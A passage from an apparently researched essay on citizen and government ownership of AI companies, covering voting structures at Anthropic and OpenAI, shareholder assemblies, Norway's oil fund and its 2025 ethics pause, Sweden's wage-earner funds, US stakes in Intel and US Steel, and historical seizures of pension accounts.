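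The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four, using a special share that pays no income and never expires. Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and can renew their own one-year terms indefinitely. This may protect the company's safety commitments from shareholders who want quicker profits. Citizens have no vote in choosing the trustees, even though the trustees' job is to consider humanity's interests.

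Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but they have no general vote either. Their Class N shares pay the same as Class A shares but carry almost no voting rights. Both companies also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google has agreed to provide more financing under certain conditions. Zinner stresses that such contract rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a company that can withhold chips or money has leverage close to that of workers who can strike, which a citizen with the same kind of share lacks.

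Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N shares, which would generally become Class A shares if the fund transferred them to people outside the company. Citizens who received them would gain votes, but those votes would still be part of the public's 49.9%.

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them. The Foundation's own board chooses its new members, and when OpenAI restructured in 2025, nearly the same people sat on both boards. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing but said it hadn't decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). It doesn't appear to have listed since. Unless the terms changed, neither a new public shareholder nor a government that accepted the 5% stake discussed in July would have a say in choosing OpenAI's directors.

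Sanders's bill would require that the public receive shares of every class. Applied literally to Anthropic, that rule would create a second Class F share and a second trust share. The government and the founders might then each have half of the general vote, and the government and the trust might have to agree on the four remaining directors. The bill doesn't specify how to settle a deadlock.

Founders' shares are becoming more common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Investors have had some reason to accept this. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4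 points. The votes may not explain the returns, because successful founders may be better placed to demand control. But the record suggests that people can get a good income from shares that give them no control.

Some companies important to AI have no controlling owner. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have one vote per share and no majority holder, so a public fund with 5% of any of them would have modest but real voting power.

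### Could small holders pool their votes?

A shareholder can appoint somebody else, called a proxy, to vote on their behalf. Millions of citizens could therefore appoint an association as their proxy, and it could study each question once and vote all their shares together. In Germany, an association called DSW already does this for small investors at hundreds of company meetings a year.

If citizens' accounts held 10% of a company and the owners of half those shares joined one association, the association would control a 5% block. It could achieve more by persuading other investors. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three of the twelve seats on its board after large funds supported the firm's candidates. The campaign reportedly cost about $12.5 million, which an association with a million members could raise by collecting $12.50 from each.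 But ExxonMobil had no controlling shareholder. The same campaign at Meta would have failed if Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes, had opposed it.

Managers can also collect standing voting instructions from shareholders. In 2025 the SEC's staff allowed ExxonMobil to offer individual investors a programme that automatically votes their shares as the board recommends. In a citizen-ownership scheme, the default for people who do nothing might therefore matter more than the right to choose. Assigning everyone to an independent association they could leave would create a much larger voting bloc than asking them to join one. It would also give the association's leaders a lot of power, so members would need a way to replace them.

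### Juries of shareholders

Hart and colleagues propose an assembly of a fund's investors, chosen by lot. Its members would hear evidence, discuss it, and then decide or recommend how the fund should vote on environmental, social and political questions. ECGI describes assemblies of roughly 100 to 150 people.

Members of a small group have a reason to pay attention because each vote is more likely to matter. When opinion is evenly split, one member of a 125-person assembly has about a 1 in 14 chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with 1 in 4,000 for one of 10 million shareholders. But a small sample can misjudge a close question. If 60% of all investors would support a proposal after hearing the evidence, an assembly of 125 would support it about 99% of the time. If only 52% would, the assembly would reject it about one time in three.

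The assembly's makeup also depends on how names are drawn. If each dollar invested counted as a ticket, around 109 of the 125 members would come from the richest tenth of American households, based on their 87.3% share of equities. Giving each person one ticket would avoid this, but someone with $100 invested would have as much influence as someone with $1 million, and large investors might move their money elsewhere. If every citizen held equal shares, the two methods would be equivalent.

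Hart and colleagues credit Cooper and Bauer with pioneering the idea at Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch pension fund for shop workers. The fund had earlier let members vote on how actively it should press companies on sustainability. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets reported in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (2021) that two-thirds of those who took part wanted the fund to do more, even when they expected lower returns. In 2023 Meta and researchers at Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. The participants were members of the public, not shareholders, and Meta remained free to ignore them.

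An assembly that directed the votes of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together would control 29% of the votes cast at a typical large company. That share gives it about 41% of the power under the formula, if nobody else has a large block. Separate assemblies for each firm would represent investors' differences more accurately, but they would often disagree, which would reduce their influence. Neither arrangement would help small shareholders at a company whose founder holds a majority of the votes.

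### A veto for outside shareholders

The minority veto that Trammell and Ho mention would work even against a majority owner. A law or charter could require certain decisions to have the approval of most outside shareholders as well as a majority of all votes.

Outside shareholders can restrain a controlling owner when the law gives them a separate vote. Since 2011, Israel has given them a veto on a narrow question, the pay of controlling owners and their relatives who work as executives. In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020), Fried, Kamar and Yafeh found that the veto reduced this pay and that some of these executives quit or worked for nothing, apparently because shareholders would have refused to approve their pay.

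Outside shareholders can easily reject executive pay because doing so saves them money, but blocking the removal of safety rules might require them to give up profits. Large funds would also cast most of the outside votes unless the law put citizens' shares in a separate class. Anthropic's trust and founders have shown that one share can carry decisive rights without any claim on profits, so lawyers could probably write a similar share for a citizens' assembly. It might let the assembly block specific decisions, such as weakening the company's safety commitments, but not run the business.

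A veto can only stop changes, so it couldn't make a company pay dividends or slow down a project that its existing rules allowed. Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders have no obvious reason to give up control, so a government would probably have to require the veto by law.

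## Do governments use their shares to steer companies?

A public fund avoids some of the problems of small shareholders because it holds a block of votes and employs people to cast them, but citizens then depend on the fund to vote as they would want. Norway has more experience with such a fund than almost any other democracy. Its Government Pension Fund Global, usually called the oil fund, holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per Norwegian, according to Zuckerman.

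### From a voter to a boardroom

Suppose a Norwegian wants Microsoft to stop selling a particular AI service to armies. She has no shares in Norway's oil fund, so she has to start by voting in a parliamentary election, which is held every four years. She must choose one party for its positions on schools, taxes, defence and everything else, and hardly anybody chooses one for its views on how the fund should vote its shares.

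Even if a Norwegian voter's party wins an election, it won't decide how Norway's sovereign wealth fund votes its Microsoft shares. Parliament approves the main choices, including how much of the fund goes into shares and which kinds of company it should avoid. The Ministry of Finance turns these into instructions for Norges Bank, the central bank. The main instruction is to earn the highest possible return at an acceptable risk. In a March 2026 white paper, the Norwegian government describes the fund as "not a policy tool for pursuing objectives other than long-term saving". A voter whose aim would cost the fund money is therefore at a disadvantage.

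Norges Bank Investment Management casts the fund's shareholder votes independently of the finance ministry. This independence protects companies from politicians and lets the government tell other countries that the fund's votes are not Norwegian foreign policy. But it also means that citizens could persuade the finance minister and still not change how the fund votes.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned the equivalent of 1.5% of every listed company in the world in 2021, according to *NBIM prepares to up voting transparency* (2021). If it voted against Microsoft's directors, they would keep their seats unless most other shareholders did the same. Even new directors would normally let managers decide which contracts to sign.

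In the United States, public support for shared ownership of AI companies has not yet become law. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Sanders's bill would require that transfer, but it has not advanced since he introduced it.

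### How Norway's fund votes

The fund usually votes with management, partly because most resolutions are routine. In *Long-term value*, Norges Bank Investment Management reports that it voted at 10,873 shareholder meetings in 2025 and followed the board's recommendation on 94% of resolutions. But in the first half of the year, it opposed at least one proposal at about a third of meetings, according to the manager's *Our voting*.

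The Norwegian wealth fund's support for environmental and social causes has fallen. The fund backed 73 sustainability proposals from shareholders in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to the pensions magazine IPE. ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record* reports that the campaign group Future in Our Hands examined 23 important votes at 12 oil and gas companies in 2025 and found only three cases in which the fund voted against a director to show disapproval.

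The fund's main way to gain influence beyond its own 1.5% is to publish its votes five days before each shareholder meeting, with reasons whenever it opposes the board. Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich (2026), in *Leading by Example*, estimate that an announced "no" raises opposition among other shareholders by 2.8 percentage points on average. More directors leave their boards after such votes. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement* (2026), the effect is larger if the fund has met the company first, perhaps because other investors assume that it learned something there. Wegerich works for the fund's manager, which would like its votes to matter. But 2.8 points is a modest claim, and an effect of that size would rarely turn a board's victory into a defeat.

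Researchers at the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH) and the London School of Economics studied about 700 announced votes by Norway's sovereign wealth fund on proposals where the result looked close. The fund opposed management in about a third of them, and the company's share price then rose by 0.6% to 1.5% on average, according to NHH's *When Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Speaks Up, the Market Listens*. Investors apparently expect the fund's opposition to make companies more valuable. That is good for Norwegians' income, but it is little evidence of whether the fund could get a company to do something that lowered its profits.

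Tesla is the best-known case in which the fund opposed management and lost. In November 2025 Tesla asked shareholders to approve a stock award for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. The fund, which owned just over 1% of the company (Manifest's *Elon Musk Tesla Shareholders CEO Pay Award*), voted against the award because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and the company's dependence on one man (Bloomberg's *Tesla’s $1 Trillion Musk Award Opposed by Norway Wealth Fund*, 2025). More than 75% of the votes favoured the award (LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s $1 trillion Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval*, 2025), so investors with about a quarter of the votes would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Texas law also let Musk vote his own large stake (Reuters' *Norwegian opposition complicates Musk's path to $1 trillion pay deal*, 2025).

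Norway's sovereign wealth fund had already opposed an earlier pay package for Musk twice. *Elon Musk gave the cold shoulder to Norway’s $1.4 trillion sovereign wealth* (Confino, 2025) describes text messages in which Musk showed his annoyance with the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen. The opposition bothered Musk but didn't change his pay.

### The fund stops excluding companies

A shareholder who can't win a vote can still sell. Since 2004 Norway's sovereign wealth fund has had ethical guidelines under which it sells its shares in companies involved in serious wrongdoing and publishes their names. An independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies to exclude, and Norges Bank made the final decision. A sale does little direct damage to a big company, because somebody else buys the shares, but exclusion by the world's largest such fund is embarrassing.

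In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel used in the Palestinian territories. The US government objected publicly. The council was also planning to look at technology companies. A UN special rapporteur had accused Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, of giving Israel almost government-wide access to their cloud and AI technology.

Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg acted without waiting for the council's conclusions. On November 4, parliament voted 85 to 17 for a review of the guidelines (Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025)), and three days later the ministry adopted temporary rules. The council could still warn Norges Bank about a company but could no longer recommend excluding it. Companies the fund had already excluded stayed out.

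Stoltenberg said he feared that the fund would be forced to sell its shares in large technology companies. The seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares, according to a speech reported in European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that up to $230 billion of technology holdings were at risk. Stoltenberg argued that if the fund sold them, it would no longer follow the world market, and that the sale could threaten the welfare state the fund helps pay for. The Greens' leader, Arild Hermstad, replied that a large enough company could now do as it liked (The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025)).

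### Did the income weaken the owner?

The fund will pay for about 27% of Norway's central government budget in 2026, so Norwegians have a lot to lose from lower returns. If the fund had sold its $230 billion of shares in the seven companies at market prices, it would have bought other shares with the money, and the cost would have been any extra return it missed. If the seven went on to beat the rest of the market by five percentage points a year, that cost would be about $11.5 billion a year, nearly a fifth of the roughly $63 billion the fund expects to earn in a normal year after inflation. If they trailed the market by the same amount, the fund would gain just as much. Excluding only Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet would have had a smaller effect either way.

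Fear of the American government is the other plausible explanation, and it is hard to separate from the first. A case from 2006 helps a little. That year the fund excluded Walmart, then one of the largest companies in the world, over its treatment of workers. The American ambassador complained, but Norway kept the exclusion in place until 2019. The fund's stake was worth only about $400 million when it excluded the company, and the fund paid for a much smaller part of the budget then. So Norway was willing to annoy Washington when little money was involved. But the United States had not threatened its allies with tariffs in 2006 as it did in 2025, and this difference might explain the change equally well.

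I would not call the suspension a failure of citizens' control over the fund, because an elected parliament voted for it by a wide margin. Some voters wanted the fund to sell its shares in these companies, and others wanted to protect its income.

 Still, the public's financial interest gave the companies a protection that they had not asked for and did not pay for.

The review may make that protection permanent. On October 15, 2026, a commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former head of the central bank, proposed that Norges Bank normally try to influence a company before excluding it, and that the council assess companies without recommending what to do about them (NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026)). The bank would also have to consider whether an exclusion would leave the fund broadly invested and how the company's home country might react.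 Schjerva (2026), in *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, calls the first consideration "too big to exclude" and argues that the second rewards countries for making threats.

The proposals would also make it harder for citizens to follow decisions about excluding companies. Norges Bank would still publish the names of excluded companies and its reasons, but *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) reports that the council's advice would become secret. Norwegians would then learn about the warnings the bank acted on, but not the ones it rejected.

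The government will consult the public before making a proposal to parliament. It may struggle to pass one with its usual partners because the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes it needs for its budget, strongly oppose the commission's plan to let the fund buy shares in some nuclear weapons makers (Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026)).

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

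Norway never set out to control companies. Swedish trade unions did, and the country's employers fought them for more than fifteen years.

The plan grew out of the unions' wage policy. They asked for similar pay for similar work at every company, which meant holding back wages at the most profitable ones and leaving the owners with larger profits. To correct this, Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main union confederation, proposed in 1975 that larger companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to funds run by the unions. Workers would get no shares or dividends of their own.

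This is the same kind of dilution as in Sanders's bill, but much slower. If a company's yearly profit was 10% of its value, the funds would own half of it after about 35 years, or after about 18 years if the profit was 20%. Meidner said the purpose was to take power from the existing owners.

LO adopted the plan in 1976. Its political allies, the Social Democrats, lost that year's election after 44 almost unbroken years in government, although a dispute over nuclear power probably hurt them more than the plan did. Employers' organisations paid for a long advertising campaign against the funds. On October 4, 1983, about 75,000 people marched against the funds in Stockholm, in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history.

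By then the Social Democrats were back in office and had weakened the plan. The version that began in 1984 had five regional funds, which bought existing shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop in 1990. The government appointed the funds' boards, choosing most members to represent employees. Even the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, disliked the result, and during the final debate a photographer caught him writing a rhyme that called the funds crap.

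Sweden's wage-earner funds ended up with a few percent of the country's stock market. Pontusson and Kuruvilla found in *Swedish Wage-Earner Funds* (1992) that the funds behaved much like other institutional investors. The centre-right government that took office in 1991 abolished them and put much of the money into research foundations and venture capital.

Employers might have fought any new tax on profits this hard. But Sweden had another public fund that bought shares, the Fourth National Pension Fund, which started in 1974 to pay pensions. It survived the 1990s and still exists. The comparison suggests that owners will accept a public shareholder whose purpose is income but will spend heavily to get rid of one whose purpose is control, even after politicians have removed most of the control from the plan.

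Ordinary Swedes also had little reason to defend the funds. Workers lost nothing they could see when the funds closed, unlike Alaskans, who would notice at once if they lost their dividend. Meidner had left out individual shares because he wanted to keep ownership collective, and as a result the funds probably had fewer defenders.

### Intel and US Steel

By Schena's count, the Trump administration has made 30 deals for stakes in companies since January 2025, worth a total of $27 billion. Two of them separate income from control almost completely.

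In August 2025 the US government got almost 10% of Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved. The Department of Commerce holds the shares. The government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. It also got an option to buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip factories, which gives Intel a reason to keep them.

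By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker. That would be roughly $44 billion, or about $130 for each American. No American has received any of it. Income from such stakes goes to the government, and Schena notes that no rule sets the money aside for any purpose.

US Steel is the opposite case. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought it in June 2025, the US government demanded a "golden share", a single share that pays nothing but carries special powers. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters or production abroad, cut its promised investment or close certain plants early, and the president can appoint one director. Trump or someone he chooses holds these powers while he is in office, after which they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

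The share has already had an effect. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary reportedly told the company's chief executive that Trump would block the move, and US Steel reversed its decision within days. That helped the plant's workers, but they had no right to ask for the veto, and a president who didn't need votes in Illinois might not have intervened.

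| Public stake | Income | Control | Who exercises it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway's oil fund | Pays for about 27% of the 2026 budget | About 1.5% of a typical listed company | Norges Bank, independently of ministers |
| Swedish funds, 1984 to 1991 | Went towards state pensions | Up to 8% of a company's votes for each fund | Boards that the government appointed |
| Intel stake | Goes to the government, with no set use | Votes that mostly follow Intel's board | Department of Commerce |
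| US Steel golden share | None | Veto over a list of decisions, and one director | The president |

### Regulating a company and owning it

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that no government can own part of an AI company and treat it fairly. The federal government regulates these companies, buys from them, taxes them and can prosecute them. In *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, DeHaven (2026) compares a government that also owns shares to a referee with a financial stake in one of the teams. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) expect regulators to be lenient with companies whose value the government wants to protect, and officials to give those companies contracts that a smaller rival deserved.

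A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*.

But the government already gains when these companies earn more, because it takes 21% of their taxable profit through the corporate income tax. If a company earns $100 and pays the full rate, $79 is left. A 5% stake would give the government a claim on only about $4 of that, while a 50% stake would give it a claim on almost $40. Unlike a stake, though, the tax applies to every company. A government that owns part of OpenAI but none of its newest competitor gains when OpenAI beats that competitor, and this seems to be the stronger half of Cato's argument.

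Wilkins and Tucker point out that many countries own parts of large companies and use their stakes to limit the movement of jobs abroad. They think shares could give the public a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They dislike the way Trump made the Intel deal, with almost no public discussion, but not the idea of a public stake.

Volkswagen offers some evidence for each side. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes, and a special law lets it block major decisions. Employees have half of the seats on the supervisory board, which can approve moving a plant only by a two-thirds majority. In 2024, managers wanted to close German factories but agreed to cut jobs gradually instead. The union's strikes probably mattered at least as much as the state's votes.

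Volkswagen also cheated on emissions tests for years while Lower Saxony's representatives sat on its board, until American regulators exposed the fraud in 2015. The state's premier, Stephan Weil, let the company see a speech about the scandal before he gave it in the state parliament, as Cato would predict. Yet prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. The state held about 12% of the company's equity, so the fine cost it roughly €120 million as a shareholder, but it received the whole €1 billion as a government. A safety rule that delays a new AI model brings in no such payment, so a government that owned shares would find it harder to resist relaxing the rule.

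Government stakes in AI companies raise a further problem that stakes in carmakers don't. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* warns that the government would own part of the companies that shape what Americans read and believe. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that officials could use a stake to influence a chatbot's answers about the government or to get users' conversations.

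### A president's leverage

Public ownership could give a president more power over AI companies without giving citizens any more. Trump already puts pressure on companies without owning them. In August 2025 he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and about two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government a stake. Huddleston and DeHaven describe how the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. With a block of shares, a president could vote as well as threaten, and could present the pressure as protecting the public's investment.

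Cato wants Congress to ban such stakes and sell the existing ones. Supporters of public ownership would rather keep the shares out of the president's direct control. Sanders's bill would give the shares' voting rights to a commission whose members the president could remove only for specific causes. That protection may be weak. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep two members of independent agencies, who had similar legal protection, out of their posts while they challenged their dismissals.

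Norway limits political control of companies partly by capping its fund's holdings. The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, so even a government that seized control of the fund could not use it to run a company. An American fund with the same limit would be much less useful to a president who wanted to bully a company, but it would also lose the power to block company decisions, which Sanders wants the public to have.

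The Intel agreement limits presidential interference by committing most of the government's votes to the board, so citizens can't use those votes either. A golden share could, for example, require a company to get the consent of Congress, instead of the president, before weakening its safety rules. Congress is slow and often deadlocked, but that matters less for a veto than for running a business, because the old rules would stay in force until Congress agreed to the change.

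Publishing votes in advance would be a simpler safeguard. Sanders's commission would have to disclose its votes only every three months, after most of the meetings were over. Norway's fund announces its votes five days ahead, which lets newspapers and members of parliament object, though it leaves them little time to change the fund's decision.

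## How can a stake or a dividend be taken away?

Revocation ends a citizen's claim or strips it of value. This goes further than a fund voting badly, which leaves citizens still owning the fund. The table lists eight methods, roughly from mildest to harshest, and only the last two involve taking the asset.

| Method | Who can do it | Procedure | Would holders notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep profits in the company | Directors | Board decision | Only if they expected a dividend |
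| Dilute the stake | Directors, sometimes with shareholders' approval | Issue new shares to other people | Rarely, since they own as many shares as before |
| Move profits to another entity | Whoever controls both companies | Contracts that favour the other company | Hardly ever, without an audit or a lawsuit |
| Impose a special tax | Legislature | Ordinary law | Only as a smaller dividend, unless they follow the news |
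| Change the payout rule | Legislature, trustees or the parties to a contract | New law, yearly budget or renegotiation | At once if the payment falls, slowly if inflation erodes it |
| Close the scheme to new members | Legislature | Law with a cut-off date | Existing holders lose nothing |
| Exchange the asset for a state promise | Legislature | Law, often with a deadline for opting out | Yes, but few could say what the promise is worth |
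| Seize the asset | Government or legislature | Decree or law | Yes, if it was in their own names |

A company can reduce citizens' dividend by issuing new shares. Suppose citizens own 5% of an AI company that earns $100 billion a year and pays out 40% of its profit, which gives them a dividend of $2 billion. If the company issues enough new shares to cut their stake to 4%, and the total payout stays the same, their dividend falls to $1.6 billion. They may not be poorer overall, since investors who pay full price for the new shares add money to the company.

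Now suppose the founder privately owns a second company, which charges the first one $50 billion a year to use its AI model. The government also takes a quarter of the remaining profit in a special tax. The citizens' dividend falls to $600 million, although they still own all their original shares. The board could cut the dividend to zero by spending the after-tax profit on data centres.

Russian oil companies made heavy use of the second-company method. Black, Kraakman and Tarassova estimated that the people who controlled Yukos skimmed off more than 30 cents of every dollar of its revenue in 1996. A shareholder can sue over such a deal, but has to find out about it first. At a company with rules like SpaceX's, the shareholder would also need to gather 3% of the shares.

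Alaska's legislators changed the payout in practice without touching the fund's principal, and OpenAI's investors negotiated an end to its profit cap. The best evidence on the harsher methods comes from pension accounts, which, like the accounts in UBC schemes, held investments in each person's name that the owner could not withdraw for decades. *Reversing Pension Privatization* (Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), counts 30 countries that moved some or all of their public pensions into private accounts between 1981 and 2014. By 2018, 18 of them had cut back or ended the accounts.

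### Argentina, 2008

From 1994, Argentine workers could put their pension contributions into privately managed personal accounts. According to PBS's *Argentina Responds to Global Financial Crisis* (2008), 9.5 million people had such accounts by October 2008. The funds held about $30 billion, or roughly $3,200 per account, and their investments had lost 40% on average that year.

President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced on October 21 that the state would take over the accounts. The head of the fund managers' association learned of the plan from the newspapers. The lower house approved it on November 7. The Senate voted 46 to 18 in favour two weeks later, after almost 12 hours of debate, as MercoPress' *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008) reports. The whole process took 30 days.

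By the time the law took effect in December, the assets were worth $23 billion. The Associated Press's *Argentina Makes Pension Fund Takeover Official* (2008) reports that the state also gained $4.5 billion a year in contributions and could spend the assets as long as it paid pensions on time. In return, the law guaranteed pensions "equal or greater" than those under the private system. In the ILO book *Reversing Pension Privatizations* (2018), Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues point out that this guarantee was nearly impossible to define, because the private accounts had never guaranteed any particular pension.

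Account holders noticed, but few objected. In a poll late that year, 89.5% of Argentines supported government control of pensions. The managers charged high fees, and many people blamed the financial industry for the country's economic collapse in 2001 and 2002. It is also hard to feel strongly about an account that has just lost 40% and won't pay out for 20 years. Most holders had never received anything from their accounts, and in 2004 the private funds paid only 3.8% of the pension system's benefits.

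The government had its own reasons for taking over the pension funds, since much of what they held was its own debt. A US embassy cable reproduced in Scoop's *Argentina* puts 60% of their assets in federal government securities. The state also gained shares in dozens of Argentine companies. A rule had limited the funds to 5% of the votes at any company, however many shares they owned, but Fernández abolished it by decree in 2011. The state could then use all its votes and appoint more directors.

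The ILO paper presents the private accounts as a failure and the takeover as an improvement. On that view, a majority chose to replace a bad scheme. Argentina did extend pensions to many older people who had contributed too little to qualify, though it had begun doing so before 2008. But a person who had saved for 14 years still lost the account. Citizens with AI shares could also be outvoted by people who would rather have a bigger state pension.

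### Hungary and Poland

After winning Hungary's 2010 election, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party redirected workers' private pension contributions to the state for 14 months. It then told three million account holders to hand over their savings or lose the right to a state pension, according to Professional Pensions. About 102,000 of them, or 3.2%, kept their accounts.

IPE's *Pension funds transfer €12bn to Hungarian government* (2011) puts the transfer at 2.9 trillion forints (€11.8 billion), or close to €4,000 for each person who gave in. The state planned to cancel about 1.5 trillion forints of its own bonds. *The reform of the Hungarian pension system*, a briefing, adds that another 780 billion would cover deficits in the state pension budget in 2011 and 2012. These two plans alone would use almost four-fifths of the money.

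Hungarians disliked the takeover but did not turn against the party responsible. OSW, a Polish research institute, reported that 37% had a good opinion of the reform, while support for the ruling party was around 70%. The credit rating agency Moody's called the takeover a key factor behind its downgrade of Hungary's debt, so the government faced some consequences, though from its creditors rather than from voters.

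Poland took only part of each member's private pension account. On February 3, 2014, the pension funds handed 51.5% of their assets to the state social insurance institution and cancelled the same percentage of the units in every account. The Polish Ministry of Finance's *Information on the transfer of part of open pension funds’ assets* values the transfer at 153 billion złoty. The transferred assets included 130 billion złoty of Treasury bonds, which the Treasury cancelled, cutting the state's debt by 7.6% of national output. The state guaranteed members future pensions worth the amount they had lost.

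Accounting rules made this exchange very attractive to the government. A Treasury bond counts as government debt, but a promise to pay future state pensions does not. In a 2014 letter, *Ex-ante consultation on registration in GFS and in national accounts*, the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, told Poland to record no liability for the new pension entitlements. Poland therefore owed its citizens about as much as before but reported much less debt.

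The promise may have been worth as much as the bonds, because the state credits it to a sub-account that grows with the economy, and that growth could exceed the bond interest. But a later parliament can change the growth rule or raise the retirement age, and a pensioner can't sell the promise to someone who trusts parliament more.

The law also stopped members' future contributions to the private funds by default. Members who wanted to keep contributing had to say so during a few months in 2014, when the funds could not advertise. About 2.5 million of more than 16 million members did so. Jakubowski (2016) argues that the advertising ban contributed to the sharp fall in contributions.

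Poland's constitution did not protect the accounts. The country's human rights ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, accepted that the money was legally public and saw no grounds to challenge the cancellation as a violation of property rights. In 2015 the Constitutional Tribunal upheld the changes except for the advertising ban, as Radio Kraków reported. Members had received statements in their own names, and their heirs could inherit the money, but neither fact made it private property. The same argument could apply to a UBC account that a government creates and funds, unless the law clearly states that the citizen owns the assets.

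### Britain stops giving accounts to newborns

Britain closed its Child Trust Fund to new children. From 2005 the government had given £250 to every eligible child born since September 2002, and £500 to those from poorer families. The money went into an account that the child could withdraw from at 18, and the government added a second payment when the child turned seven.

The coalition that took office in 2010 decided that the scheme was unaffordable. It cut the payments that August, and under the *Savings Accounts and Health in Pregnancy Grant Act 2010*, children born on or after January 3, 2011 got no account. This saved about £500 million a year. The roughly six million existing accounts continued, and *Child Trust Fund*, a guide from the tax authority HMRC, still says that "the money belongs to the child".

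Closure was politically easy because the people it affected had not been born. Families who already had an account lost nothing except any later payments. Many young people also don't seem to know about their accounts. In 2025 more than 750,000 people over 18 had not claimed theirs, which held about £2,200 on average. A government can wind down a scheme without angering owners who don't know they own anything.

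The US Congress wrote a similar closure into Trump Accounts by limiting the $1,000 deposit to children born through 2028. Unless Congress extends it, the deposit will end without anyone having to vote against it.

### Bolivia lost the shares and kept the payment

Title is not always the safest of the three rights in a share. In Bolivia, the state took back shares that a fund held for citizens, while the payment those shares had financed grew and reached more people. Title was more secure in Poland and Britain. Poles lost half their assets but kept the rest, and British teenagers still own accounts from a scheme that has paid nothing to newborns since 2011.

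In the mid-1990s, investors doubled the capital of Bolivia's largest state companies in return for about half the shares. Müller (2016) explains in *The political economy of universal pensions in Bolivia* that the governing party had promised to distribute the remaining shares free to all adults. Instead, it put them into a collective fund, worth $2.6 billion at the end of 1997. The fund's dividends were meant to finance the Bonosol, a yearly payment of about $248 to Bolivians over 65. Only people who were adults by the end of 1995 could ever qualify.

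In 1997 the government expected 295,000 people to claim the Bonosol, but 364,261 did, and the fund's managers had to borrow. A new government stopped the payment in January 1998. The replacement paid only $60 a year and did not begin until December 2000. Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, the president who had created the Bonosol, then campaigned on restoring it, won the 2002 election and brought it back at about $240.

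The Bolivian state took the citizens' shares next. In a 2004 referendum, 67% of voters backed returning these shares in oil and gas companies to the state, according to a decree that CEDIB (2012) reproduces. In May 2006, President Evo Morales's government gave two foreign fund managers three days to surrender shares in three energy companies. Mail & Guardian's *Bolivia moves to gain control of energy firms* (2006) reports an official estimate that the shares were worth $1.5 billion. The state paid nothing for them but promised to replace the dividends.

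It did not keep that promise for long. By mid-2007 the fund had received $36 million of the $100 million a year it needed. The pipeline operator Transredes, one of the companies, had decided to invest its profits in infrastructure instead of paying a dividend. Bolivia had also raised royalties on natural gas from 18% to 50% of turnover, which left gas producers with less to pay shareholders. The fund had therefore lost income to retained profits and a special levy as well as to seizure.

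Morales abolished the Bonosol at the end of 2007, but he replaced it with the Renta Dignidad, which the government pays mostly from a tax on oil and gas. The change lowered the qualifying age to 60 and opened the payment to younger generations. It also raised the amount by a third for people without another pension, while everyone else kept the old amount. Regions, cities and universities protested because the money came out of their share of the tax, but they lost.

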